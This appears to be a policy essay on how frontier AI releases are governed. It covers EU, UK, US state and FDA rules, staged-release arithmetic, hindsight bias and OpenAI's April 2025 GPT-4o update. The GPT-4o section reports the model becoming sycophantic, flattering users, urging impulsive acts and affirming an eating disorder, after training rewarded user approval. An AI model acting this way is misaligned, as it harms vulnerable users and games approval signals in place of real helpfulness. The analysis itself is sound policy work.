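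The UK AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation, because no British law requires them to give it access to their models. The government's list of its AI work in September 2026 included no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

Voluntary testing can begin quickly and cover subjects that legislators did not anticipate. But a developer can legally shorten a test, refuse one, or release the model before the results arrive.

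### Changes approved in advance

A medical device maker generally needs new FDA permission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That rule suits hardware better than software that makers want to retrain every few months. In December 2022, Congress therefore let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The maker can then make the planned changes without applying again.

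FDA guidance from December 2024 divides a plan for AI software into three parts:

- a description of each change the maker intends to make;
- a protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with the results they must achieve, and how users will receive the update;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

A 2019 FDA discussion paper, which introduced an early version of the idea, uses a hypothetical example to show how a plan works. A program in an intensive care unit analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it on data from real use to reduce false alarms without missing more real emergencies. If the retrained program achieves this in the prescribed tests, the maker can release the update without a new review, recording the change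 and informing users.

In a second version of the example, retraining lets the program predict instability 15 minutes before it begins, and the maker wants to advertise this. The plan didn't cover this use, so the maker needs a new review.

The required test result can be a precise figure. Suppose the maker must test each update on 500 real emergencies, and the 95% confidence interval for the share it catches must lie entirely above 87%. An update that catches 460 (92%) passes because its interval starts at about 89%, but one that catches 445 (89%) fails because its interval starts at about 86%. Since the FDA approved the 87% threshold beforehand, the maker can't lower it to 85% after seeing the result.

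A plan of this kind would be hard to write for a whole chatbot. The FDA expects the plan to cover a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test and that keep the device within its intended use. A general-purpose chatbot has no single intended use, and its updates are seldom that specific. A developer could more easily write a plan for one part of the system, such as a filter that must block at least 99% of a fixed set of dangerous requests after each update.

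### The duties side by side

The table lists the main duties. The EU deadlines for general-purpose models come mostly from the Code of Practice. The heavier duties in the three state laws apply only to large developers.

| Rules | Before release | At release | After release | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold. Complete a full risk assessment | Model Report to the AI Office | Monitor. First incident report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days | New assessment before a planned change that would undermine the report's justification. Updated report to the AI Office within five business days of completion |
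| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Conformity assessment and monitoring plan | Declaration of conformity. Entry in an EU database for most listed uses | Monitor. Incidents to the national authority within 2 to 15 days | New conformity assessment after a substantial modification |
| California (since January 2026) | Public framework. Internal-use summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | Public transparency report | Incidents to the same office within 15 days | New transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, by the day of its release |
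| New York (from January 2027) | Registration and public framework. Internal-use summaries to DIGIT within 30 days of each quarter's end | As in California | Incidents to DIGIT within 72 hours | As in California |
| Illinois (from January 2027, with the framework and audit from 2028) | Public framework. Internal-use summaries to the emergency management agency, normally every three months | As in California | Incidents to the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours. Yearly audit | As in California |
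| FDA, devices with a change plan | FDA reviews the device and the plan | Sale with the FDA's permission | Deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, normally within 30 days | Planned changes must pass the tests in the plan. Other significant changes need a new review |

The FDA's rule ties a decision most closely to the evidence available at the time, because the maker must state what result would justify an update before anyone has seen results for it. The EU's Code of Practice comes next, because a company must describe what would make its justification fail and revise the report when new evidence undermines it. The Act's duties for high-risk systems are partly tied to stages, since the provider must plan its monitoring and later changes in advance. The dated test reports in the technical file would also help an inspector detect temporal leakage, but the Act lacks the explicit limit Paz wants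 on what each assessment may use.

The state laws mostly require developers to produce documents. A developer has to summarise its assessments by the day of release, but it doesn't have to say when each result became available or what would change its conclusion. It also decides what counts as a "substantially modified" model, since the laws only require its framework to explain how it decides. Two provisions depend on what the developer knew. The time limits for reporting an incident start when the developer discovers the incident or, in New York and Illinois, has good reason to believe one occurred. All three laws also ban misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances". A regulator would therefore have to judge a reassuring claim by the evidence available when the developer made it.

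### Are the laws too heavy or too weak?

Opponents of state regulation argue that it slows innovation and creates conflicting rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the federal government as worried about overregulation and actively opposed to state laws on frontier AI. In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order intended to replace state laws with a uniform national policy. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, objected that the federal government was telling states not to act while doing nothing itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Wiener thinks SB 53 would make a good national standard.

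California had already dropped its most demanding proposals. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) recounts that Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, after critics objected to its new liability for harm caused by AI and its requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 for requiring disclosure instead of approval before release, which leaves companies free to experiment.

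The complaint about conflicting rules is fairly weak for these three laws. They use the same thresholds and nearly the same definitions, so a company could write one incident report within 72 hours and send it to all three states. Each state can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incidents, if one is ever adopted. The complaint would be stronger if California adopted the November recommendations and other states chose different tests. The EU postponed its high-risk duties as a concession to companies, partly because the technical standards they would need were not ready. People such as job applicants must therefore wait 16 months longer for the protections.

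Other critics argue that the laws rely too much on companies' honesty. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compares the same law with ten principles, including safety and accountability, and finds that it aligns with them only partially or vaguely.

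State fines are small for the companies involved. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as can Illinois, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the same company could owe up to $600 million. In California and New York, the fines for failing to publish a report or disclose an incident apply only to large developers, so smaller ones have duties but don't face these fines.

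Defenders can reply that an honest report is useful even without a large fine, and that a published framework gives prosecutors something definite to enforce. SB 53 also protects safety staff who report violations or serious dangers. New York's attorney general announced a unit for AI enforcement on 17 November, before the state's law had taken effect. Illinois' audits answer part of the complaint about verification, but they raise concerns about the auditors' independence. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's law on registering auditors, pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. A ban on payment by result removes the most direct incentive to favor the developer, but an auditor may still want to be hired again next year.

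There is little evidence yet on which side is right. Mumtaz and colleagues studied 480 public incidents and, in 77.1% of them, found no sign of the monitoring that Article 72 requires. But they searched for keywords in incident reports, and Article 72 did not yet apply to any of the systems, so the figure can't show that companies are breaking the law. California's first public summary of incident reports is due on 1 January 2027. It will combine the incidents and leave out the companies' names, so it may show how many incidents developers reported but not which developers reported late.

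## How much should be settled before release rather than learned from use?

Longer testing before release reduces the harm a bad system does, but it also makes people wait longer for a good one. Some facts can be learned only from use, however long the testing lasts. How much to settle beforehand depends mostly on how likely the system is to do serious harm, and on whether anyone could discover the harm and reverse the release in time.

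### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes him on this point, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." In his account, by the time the harm is apparent, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

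Collingridge also proposed ways out of his dilemma. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling say his admirers neglect them. He doubted that better prediction would be enough and wanted decisions that people could correct cheaply. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost", and advised choosing options with low fixed costs when the control cost is unknown. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the American space shuttle, and thought society should avoid decisions that it can't take in small steps.

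A chatbot that runs on its developer's own servers is easy to control at first, because the developer can switch it off. It becomes harder to control as hospitals and firms rebuild their work around it. But the dilemma is less severe for AI in one respect, because developers release similar models every few months and so know a good deal about a new model from its predecessors. Collingridge thought that experience with similar decisions could help people avoid big mistakes.

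That experience is least useful for dangers that no earlier model posed. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) discusses AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons. He argues that it may not be possible to get solid answers about such a risk until models that clearly pose it exist, and that mature methods for managing AI risks could take decades to develop. He therefore wants companies to adopt provisional safety rules early and revise them often. His argument supports testing safeguards early, but it doesn't imply that companies should release dangerous models to learn from them.

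### Approval, withdrawal and liability

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) uses an economic model to compare three ways of controlling a product that may turn out to be good or bad for society. In the model, testing before release costs money but exposes nobody to the product. After release, evidence arrives at no extra cost, but a bad product does harm for as long as it stays on the market.

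An ideal planner who ran the tests and cared about everyone would follow three thresholds. For example, a planner who is 85% confident that a product is good might keep testing, then release it if confidence reaches 95% or abandon it if confidence falls to 60%. After release, the planner might withdraw the product if confidence fell to 80%. The threshold for release is higher than the threshold for withdrawal because, before release, the planner can learn more without exposing anyone to the product.

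In practice, a company runs the tests and pays for them. In the model, the company earns the same income whether the product is good or bad, so without regulation it would release the product immediately and never withdraw it.

| Form of control | Who tests | Who decides on release | Who decides on withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Company | Company | Company, which pays damages for as long as a bad product is on sale |
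| Withdrawal power | Company | Company | Regulator |
| Authorisation | Company | Regulator | Regulator |

Which form works best depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the company. If the company captures all of it, liability for the full damage is enough, because the company then gains and loses exactly what society does. If others share the benefit, as with a vaccine that also protects people who don't take it, full liability makes the company abandon promising products too early, because it pays for all the harm of a bad product but receives only part of the value of a good one. In that case, courts should award less than the full damage.

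A withdrawal power avoids some of this discouragement. Suppose a regulator orders withdrawal at the point where liability would have led the company to withdraw voluntarily. The company pays no damages, so a release is worth more to it, and it tests for longer before giving up. It is less clear whether the company also releases earlier, because each month of waiting costs it more income, but stronger evidence at release makes an early forced withdrawal less likely.

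Authorisation works better than liability when much of the benefit goes to people other than the company. The regulator controls release directly, but the company still decides when to stop paying for tests. If the benefit to others is large enough, Henry and colleagues find that the best policy is to remove liability and set the standards for approval and withdrawal somewhat lower than the ideal planner would, so that the company keeps testing. If the benefit to others is smaller, the regulator should use the planner's standards and add some liability.

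They find a similar pattern in existing rules. Ordinary products need little approval but face significant liability. Drugs, which bring larger benefits to others, go through long clinical trials but rarely face liability. Aircraft fall in between.

An AI developer probably captures only part of what a good AI system is worth, which would favour authorisation. The "lenient" bar in that case could still be very high, because it is lenient only relative to the planner's, which rises with the damage a bad product would do. The model also assumes that all test results are public and that the company can pay whatever damages it owes. Both assumptions fit AI poorly, the second because a catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns.

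### A two-period example

Henry and colleagues leave out limited release, since in their model a product is either off the market or fully on it. A small calculation can add it. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being harmful. At full scale, each period of use is worth 10 if the system is safe and −120 if it is harmful, so a full-scale period is worth, on average:

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−120) = 9 − 12 = −3

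We assume that one period of full-scale use always reveals any harm, and that the developer stops as soon as it finds some. At 5% scale, gains and losses are both 5% of their full-scale size.

| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full release, irreversible | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| Full release, with withdrawal possible after one period | −3 | 9 | 6 |
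| 5% scale first, always reveals harm | −0.15 | 9 | 8.85 |
| 5% scale first, misses harm half the time | −0.15 | 3 | 2.85 |

The ability to withdraw the system turns a loss of 6 into a gain of 6. A small first stage that always detects harm adds another 2.85, because only a twentieth of users bear the initial risk. But if the small stage misses harm half the time, it does worse than releasing to everyone and watching closely, because it cuts the expected harm from 12 to 6.6 but gives up 8.55 in benefits while most people wait.

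If the small stage detects harm with probability d, its value is:

8.85 − 12 × (1 − d)

This exceeds 6 only if d is more than about 76%. Small stages can easily fall short of that. If the harm occurs once in 100,000 uses, reaching 76% would take about 144,000 uses.

The assumption that full-scale use always reveals harm favours immediate release. Harm can stay hidden for months, as OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal did, and a company may not act on what it finds. If full-scale use led the company to withdraw a harmful system only half the time, full release would be worth 0 instead of 6. The small stage is the better choice if its chance of stopping a harmful system is no more than about 24 percentage points below that of full-scale use.

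Testing before release changes the starting risk. With these values, if both small and full-scale use always reveal harm, starting small is better when the chance of harm is above 1 in 13 (7.7%). Below that, a full-scale period does more good than harm on average, so delaying it loses benefits. A developer should therefore keep testing or start small until the risk falls below 7.7%, and can then release widely and monitor for harm. Someone who gives harm extra weight would set a lower limit.

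### Models that nobody can recall

The ability to withdraw a system is usually a matter of degree. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) study regulators who learn about an activity only once it has begun and can undo it only at a cost. In the two-period example, a withdrawal cost of 60 would reduce the value of full release from 6 to 0. At a cost of 120, withdrawing a harmful system would be no better than leaving it in use.

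A model with public weights is at the far end of this scale. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained network, and anyone who has them can run the model. The developer can't delete other people's copies, so publishing the weights immediately is the irreversible release worth −6.

The developer could run the model on its own servers at 5% scale first and publish the weights only if it finds no harm. In the two-period example this is worth as much as a staged release of a hosted model, but only because the example ends after one period at full scale. Suppose ten full-scale periods follow, and the small stage misses harm half the time. For a hosted model, a missed harm lasts one period before the developer withdraws the system. For a published model, it lasts all ten:

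hosted: −0.15 + 90 − 6 = 83.85

published: −0.15 + 90 − 60 = 29.85

Openness has its own benefits, such as letting outsiders study and adapt the model. To make up the difference here, those benefits would have to raise the value of a safe model from 10 to 16 per period. The calculation also assumes that the harm continues at full strength. The harm this model adds could be much smaller if people build defences or other developers publish equally capable models anyway.

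A developer planning to publish weights should also settle more beforehand. In the two-period example, if a small hosted stage would always reveal harm, publishing immediately is better only when the risk is below 3.9%, about half the limit for a model the developer can withdraw. A hosted stage also can't show what people will do once they can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer can partly test for this by doing this retraining before publication.

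### Do promised studies get done?

Releasing early and learning later works only if someone does the later study and acts on it. For example, since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted "accelerated approval" to some drugs for serious illnesses based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit, usually while the drug is on sale.

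Confirmatory trials for drugs granted accelerated approval are often late. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* looked at approvals between 2012 and 2021. Of 100 required trials that were complete or due by September 2021, 54 were late. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, gives a lower share, partly because it counts many trials that were not yet due. Of 278 approvals up to the end of 2021, 104 had incomplete trials, and 35 of those (34%) had a trial past its original completion date. Four of the 35 had trials that were between 5 and 12 years late. Public insurance programmes spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on the drugs with overdue trials.

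*Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* reaches a more favourable result. It examined 30 approvals that had been waiting for confirmation for more than 3.2 years and classed 22 as on time. But 12 of those were on time only by revised deadlines, so the result depends on whether an approval with an extended deadline should count as on time.

Most promised studies eventually produce an answer. Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* counts 344 approvals up to December 2024. Of these, 189 had become full approvals, 45 had been withdrawn and 110 were still open, most of them less than five years old. Friends of Cancer Research supports the pathway, but its count fits the other evidence.

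The process has also become faster for cancer drugs. Jenei, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval*, found that the median time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024. Some of that fall may reflect shorter follow-up, since a drug approved in 2020 could not yet have been withdrawn after nine years.

Accelerated approval has a weaker record when confirmatory trials disappoint. Mauro (2024) reports on a study of 46 accelerated approvals for cancer with more than five years of follow-up. In 26 cases, confirmatory trials had not shown a clinical benefit. Yet 29 of the 46 had been converted to regular approval, so at least nine were converted without that evidence. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* quotes Cliff, one of the researchers, warning that the FDA gives up much of its leverage when it converts an approval,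 because it becomes harder to withdraw the drug or get further trials done on time. Seven drugs had received regular approval based on tumour shrinkage, which may not mean that patients live longer or better.

*US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* found eight approved non-cancer uses with a failed confirmatory trial. The failure led to the withdrawal of one use, more than 11 years after its approval, although three of the other seven passed different trials.

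Meanwhile, many patients take these drugs. RAPS's *Study*, a news report from an association of regulatory professionals, describes three cancer drugs that companies withdrew for certain uses because confirmatory trials failed. Before the withdrawals, more than a quarter of patients with the relevant cancers had received an accelerated-approval drug instead of standard treatment.

The most practical remedy is to start the later study before approval. Once a drug is on sale, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might not get it. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that trials that began before approval finished sooner. FDA's *Project Confirm* says that the agency may require this early start, and RAPS reports that a newer law strengthened this power and requires progress reports every six months.

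AI developers could do the same by choosing a comparison group, finalizing their graders and starting to collect data, all before release. A limited release could also expire on a set date unless the developer had published its results. Both measures may matter more for AI than for drugs, since drug companies were often late even with a legal duty and a regulator to enforce it. OpenAI left its forecasts for GPT-5.5 unscored, and it had no regulator waiting for the scores.

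### People who never agreed to the experiment

The two-period example adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them. Van de Poel (2015) starts from that question in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*. He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience using it to judge its risks and benefits, and argues that introducing such a technology is an experiment on society, even if no one intends it to be.

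In medicine, the usual safeguard is informed consent. Van de Poel thinks it fails here for several reasons. Nobody can identify everyone whom a technology might affect. If each of them had to agree, one person could block a technology that would help millions. And nobody can inform people of risks that are still unknown. He therefore derives 16 conditions from four broader principles of medical ethics and from the need for clear responsibilities.

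| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Exhaust other reasonable ways of learning first. Monitor, with respect for privacy. Be able and willing to change or stop the experiment. Contain the risks as far as reasonably possible. Scale up deliberately. Stay flexible and avoid lock-in. Don't undermine society's resilience |
| Doing good | Have reason to expect social benefits. Make clear who is responsible for what |
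| Respecting autonomy | Inform the people involved. Get approval from democratically legitimate bodies. Let people influence the experiment and withdraw from it |
| Justice | Exclude vulnerable people, protect them further or make sure they benefit. Share hazards and benefits fairly. Reverse any harm, or compensate for it |

Approval by a democratic body replaces individual consent, but a majority could use it to impose risks on a minority. To guard against this, van de Poel adds the rights to influence the experiment and to leave it, as well as the conditions on justice.

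A carefully staged release can meet most of the conditions on avoiding harm, but publishing a model's weights fails the condition on stopping because the weights can't be recalled. The right to withdraw is hard to guarantee even for a hosted model, since people who refuse to use a chatbot can still be targeted by scams that others write with it. Services Australia had not chosen to take part in OpenAI's training run and couldn't have withdrawn, because it didn't know about the test. Democratic approval is also largely missing, since few AI laws let a public body stop a release.

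Van de Poel's conditions can conflict with the calculation. A first stage at 5% scale is worth 8.85 in total even if all the early users are patients at one poor hospital and the benefits later go to others. His justice conditions would require the developer to protect those patients further or ensure they benefit too.

### Objections to staging

Delay also harms people, though they are harder to identify than those harmed by a bad release. If the system in the two-period example is safe, users lose 9.5 in the first period when it starts at 5% scale. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that patients did better on most of the accelerated-approval cancer drugs it covered than on existing treatments. Most of the team worked for Genentech, a drug company, and patients who get a new drug may differ from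 those who don't. Still, the result makes it plausible that waiting for full proof would have seriously harmed some patients.

Regulators may also delay for bad reasons. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator who expects others to judge the decision once the outcome is known. In the model, this regulator limits or delays approval even when no new information is coming. Defenders of staging can reply that a stage is worth the delay only while it produces evidence that could change the decision, so each stage should have a stated question and an end date.

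Another objection to waiting is that if rivals don't wait too, users may get a more dangerous product sooner, from a less careful company. The Brown University students' copy of GPT-2 showed how quickly others can undo one developer's restraint. The objection is strong when a rival is about to release something equally dangerous, because waiting then prevents little harm.

Competition is weaker as a general excuse for early release. When a developer loses customers to an equally good rival, the developer is worse off but the customers lose very little, so it will tend to overstate how much its delay harms society. If every developer assumes the others won't wait, all of them will release early, including those that would have preferred to wait together. This is a reason for common rules on staging, but the rules would need to cover most of the serious competitors, and no law currently does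 so worldwide.

Staging can also create false reassurance. In the example, a clean result from a first stage that misses harm half the time lowers the risk from 10% to about 5.3%. A manager who treats the system as proven safe may cut back monitoring just as the number of users rises twentyfold. The stage has then made the release more dangerous in one respect, even though its evidence was sound. The best protection is to state beforehand how likely the stage is to detect each important kind of harm, and to avoid reducing monitoring after access widens.

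Finally, early access is valuable, and the developer usually decides who gets it. A bank with early access to a new model may find and fix flaws in its software months before a smaller competitor can. A limited release of a defensive tool is meant to give its users some head start. But large, well-connected organisations are the easiest to vet and the most useful as customers, so a developer may choose them even if smaller ones are more exposed. Public eligibility rules like those Aspen Digital wants would help if they were based on need. Reserving places for organisations that can't afford their own security teams would also help. A head start matters less if it is short, which is another reason to set an end date for the limited release.

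## How should an earlier decision be judged once the outcome is known?

A fair reviewer judges a release decision by what the people who made it knew, or could reasonably have found out, at the time. Knowing the outcome makes this difficult. Hindsight bias makes the outcome seem more predictable than it was, and outcome bias leads reviewers to rate the same decision higher after a success than after a failure.

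### Hindsight bias

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the classic experiments. Students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between British and Gurkha forces that began in 1814. One group then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same passage with an extra sentence that presented one of the outcomes as true. For three of these groups, the sentence was false.

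Students who read no outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. That was the largest shift, but all 24 comparisons showed a shift in the same direction, averaging 10.8 percentage points.

Some of this could be legitimate learning, since an outcome can teach people something about such wars. Fischhoff asked other students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, and their answers still shifted by an average of 9.2 points. When he asked students to guess the answers of people who had not known the outcome, the average shift was 8.7 points. Telling a reviewer to ignore the outcome may therefore have very little effect.

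The outcome also changed which facts students considered important. Those who read that the British had won gave the fact that the officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" an average relevance rating of 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. Someone reviewing a failed launch may likewise give too much weight to the only email on file in which someone expressed concern.

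FORRT's replication-tracking page, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful replication and two failures. The successful one, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), repeated the "as if you didn't know" experiment with 890 people and found a moderate average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The failures are evidence against treating Fischhoff's 10.8 points as a constant, but the larger 2021 study supports the basic finding.

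### Outcome bias

Hindsight bias affects how likely an outcome seems. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether outcomes also affect how people judge decisions when the probabilities are fixed. They gave 20 students 15 medical cases. In one, a physician decides that a 55-year-old man with chest pain should have a heart operation, which would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70 but kills 8% of patients. The students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

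Students might have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where nobody could have extra information about the outcome. People still rated a gamble about 10 points higher on a 60-point scale when it won than when it lost. In another medical experiment, where participants were told that no more information existed, the difference was about 3 points, so the size of the bias varies considerably.

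Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people, each shown only one outcome. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. Seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey asked had said that outcomes shouldn't count, but only 44 people in the replication said so. Even those 44 rated successful decisions higher. Most people may therefore need convincing that judging by outcomes is a mistake.

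It isn't always a mistake. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome is fair evidence when the reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Suppose 80% of release decisions are careful, and that careful decisions turn out badly 10% of the time and careless ones 40%. After a bad outcome, the chance that the decision was careful is:

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 50%

If the reviewer can read everything the decision-maker had, the outcome adds nothing to the judgment of the earlier decision. It can still improve the next decision by showing that a type of failure is more common than people thought.

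### Three questions for a review

A review should answer three questions separately:

- Was the outcome bad?
- Was the decision poor, given its information set?
- Should the decision-maker have gathered more information?

A bad outcome doesn't settle either of the other two. Baron and Hershey note that the case for gathering more information is equally good whether things turn out well or badly, but a bad outcome makes people think of it. Whether a further test was worth running depends on estimates that someone could have made beforehand. If p is the chance that the test would prevent a bad release, L the harm that release would do, and c the cost of the test and the delay, the test is worthwhile when:

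p × L > c

Suppose a week's delay deprives users of 1 unit of benefit, and a bad update would do 50 units of harm. A week-long test that would catch a bad update is then worth running if the probability that the update is bad is above 2%.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, described the evidence the company had before launch. Willison (2025), a developer who had found the April account thin, compared the later one to a good postmortem of a service outage.

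| When | Evidence or action | Available at launch? |
|---|---|---|
| "For a while" before launch | Staff discuss the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o | Yes |
| Before launch, no date given | Offline tests, which run on fixed sets of prompts, generally look good | Yes |
| Before launch, no date given | Some expert testers say the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off | Yes |
| Before launch, no date given | In an A/B test, which compares versions of a model, a small number of users seem to like the new one | Yes |
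| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases the update to all users | – |
| 25–27 April | Early usage, user feedback and internal signals show a problem, which is clear by Sunday 27 April | No |
| 27–28 April | OpenAI changes the model's instructions late on Sunday and starts a full rollback on Monday, which takes about 24 hours | No |

The outcome was bad. OpenAI itself reported that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT answered, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew." ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so similar replies could have reached vulnerable people. But OpenAI didn't say in its accounts how many harmful replies the model gave or whether anyone was hurt, so the size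 of the harm is unknown.

It is harder to say whether the decision to launch was poor. OpenAI had favourable numbers and a vague worry from testers, and it could reverse the update quickly. It later called the launch "the wrong call", but by then it knew the outcome. The testers' worry may also look more significant now than it did then. Some of them were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy.

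How much weight OpenAI should have given its testers' unease depends on how often they also felt uneasy about good updates. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers object to 80% of the bad ones. If they also object to 20% of the good ones, an update they object to has a 31% chance of being bad. If they object to 60% of the good ones, the chance is only 13%. OpenAI hasn't published how its testers reacted to earlier updates.

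OpenAI's decision to overrule its expert testers and launch the update looks poor on the evidence available at the time. OpenAI used these testers partly to catch problems that automated tests and A/B tests might miss, so good results from those tests were a weak reason to overrule them. The A/B result was also less independent of training than it seemed. OpenAI knew before launch that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, and that its A/B tests used the same kind of ratings to measure success. A model trained to win approval could do well on such a test by flattering people.

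OpenAI's clearest failure was not gathering more information before launch. Its statement of how its models should behave discourages sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk, yet no test before launch measured it. OpenAI could have asked the testers what felt wrong and given them a few days to look for flattery. This criticism would be just as valid if the update had turned out well.

### What OpenAI changed

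OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase for some updates, in which volunteers would give feedback before launch. It said it would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. In the April account, it said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

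The promise about qualitative evidence addresses the mistake most directly, because a new sycophancy test would not catch the next fault that nobody has thought to measure. But it is the hardest promise to check, since outsiders can't see the testers' objections. The system card for GPT-6 Astra shows that by 2026 OpenAI had alignment tests that could block a model.

### How negligence law draws the line

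In negligence cases, courts consider whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen the harm and taken precautions. Some American judges compare the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm times its size, which is similar to comparing c with p × L.

The English case *Roe v Minister of Health* shows how a court can disregard knowledge gained after the event. In 1947, spinal anaesthetics left two patients paralysed. The court accepted that disinfectant had seeped into the glass ampoules through invisible cracks. Doctors knew of this danger by the 1954 appeal, but the judges found no negligence because the profession had not known of it in 1947.

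Courts don't always judge a decision by what was known when it was made. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and a former official to six years in prison for manslaughter because they had failed to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed about 300 people. Bernstein et al. (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight*, suspect that hindsight led the court to believe the defendants should have known more than they did. An appeal court later cleared the scientists and reduced the official's sentence. Hindsight may not explain the whole verdict, because the case also concerned reassuring statements made before the earthquake.

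### The EU's state-of-knowledge defence

Product liability doesn't require proof of carelessness. Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage. The directive counts software as a product and, according to DataGuidance's news item *EU*, treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. Damage includes medically recognised psychological harm.

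The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The word "objective" makes this stricter than a standard based on what the company itself knew. A developer that had never heard of sycophancy could not use the defence if researchers elsewhere knew how to detect it.

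The relevant period also continues after release for as long as the product remains within the manufacturer's control, and the directive defines control to include the ability to supply software updates. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers therefore has to keep up with new knowledge for as long as it offers the service.

Suppose a developer releases a chatbot in February 2027, researchers publish a way to detect a dangerous fault in June, and the fault injures a user in August. The developer can't rely on what scientists knew in February. It also can't argue that the chatbot was safe on release if an update caused the fault, or if the developer failed to supply a necessary safety update.

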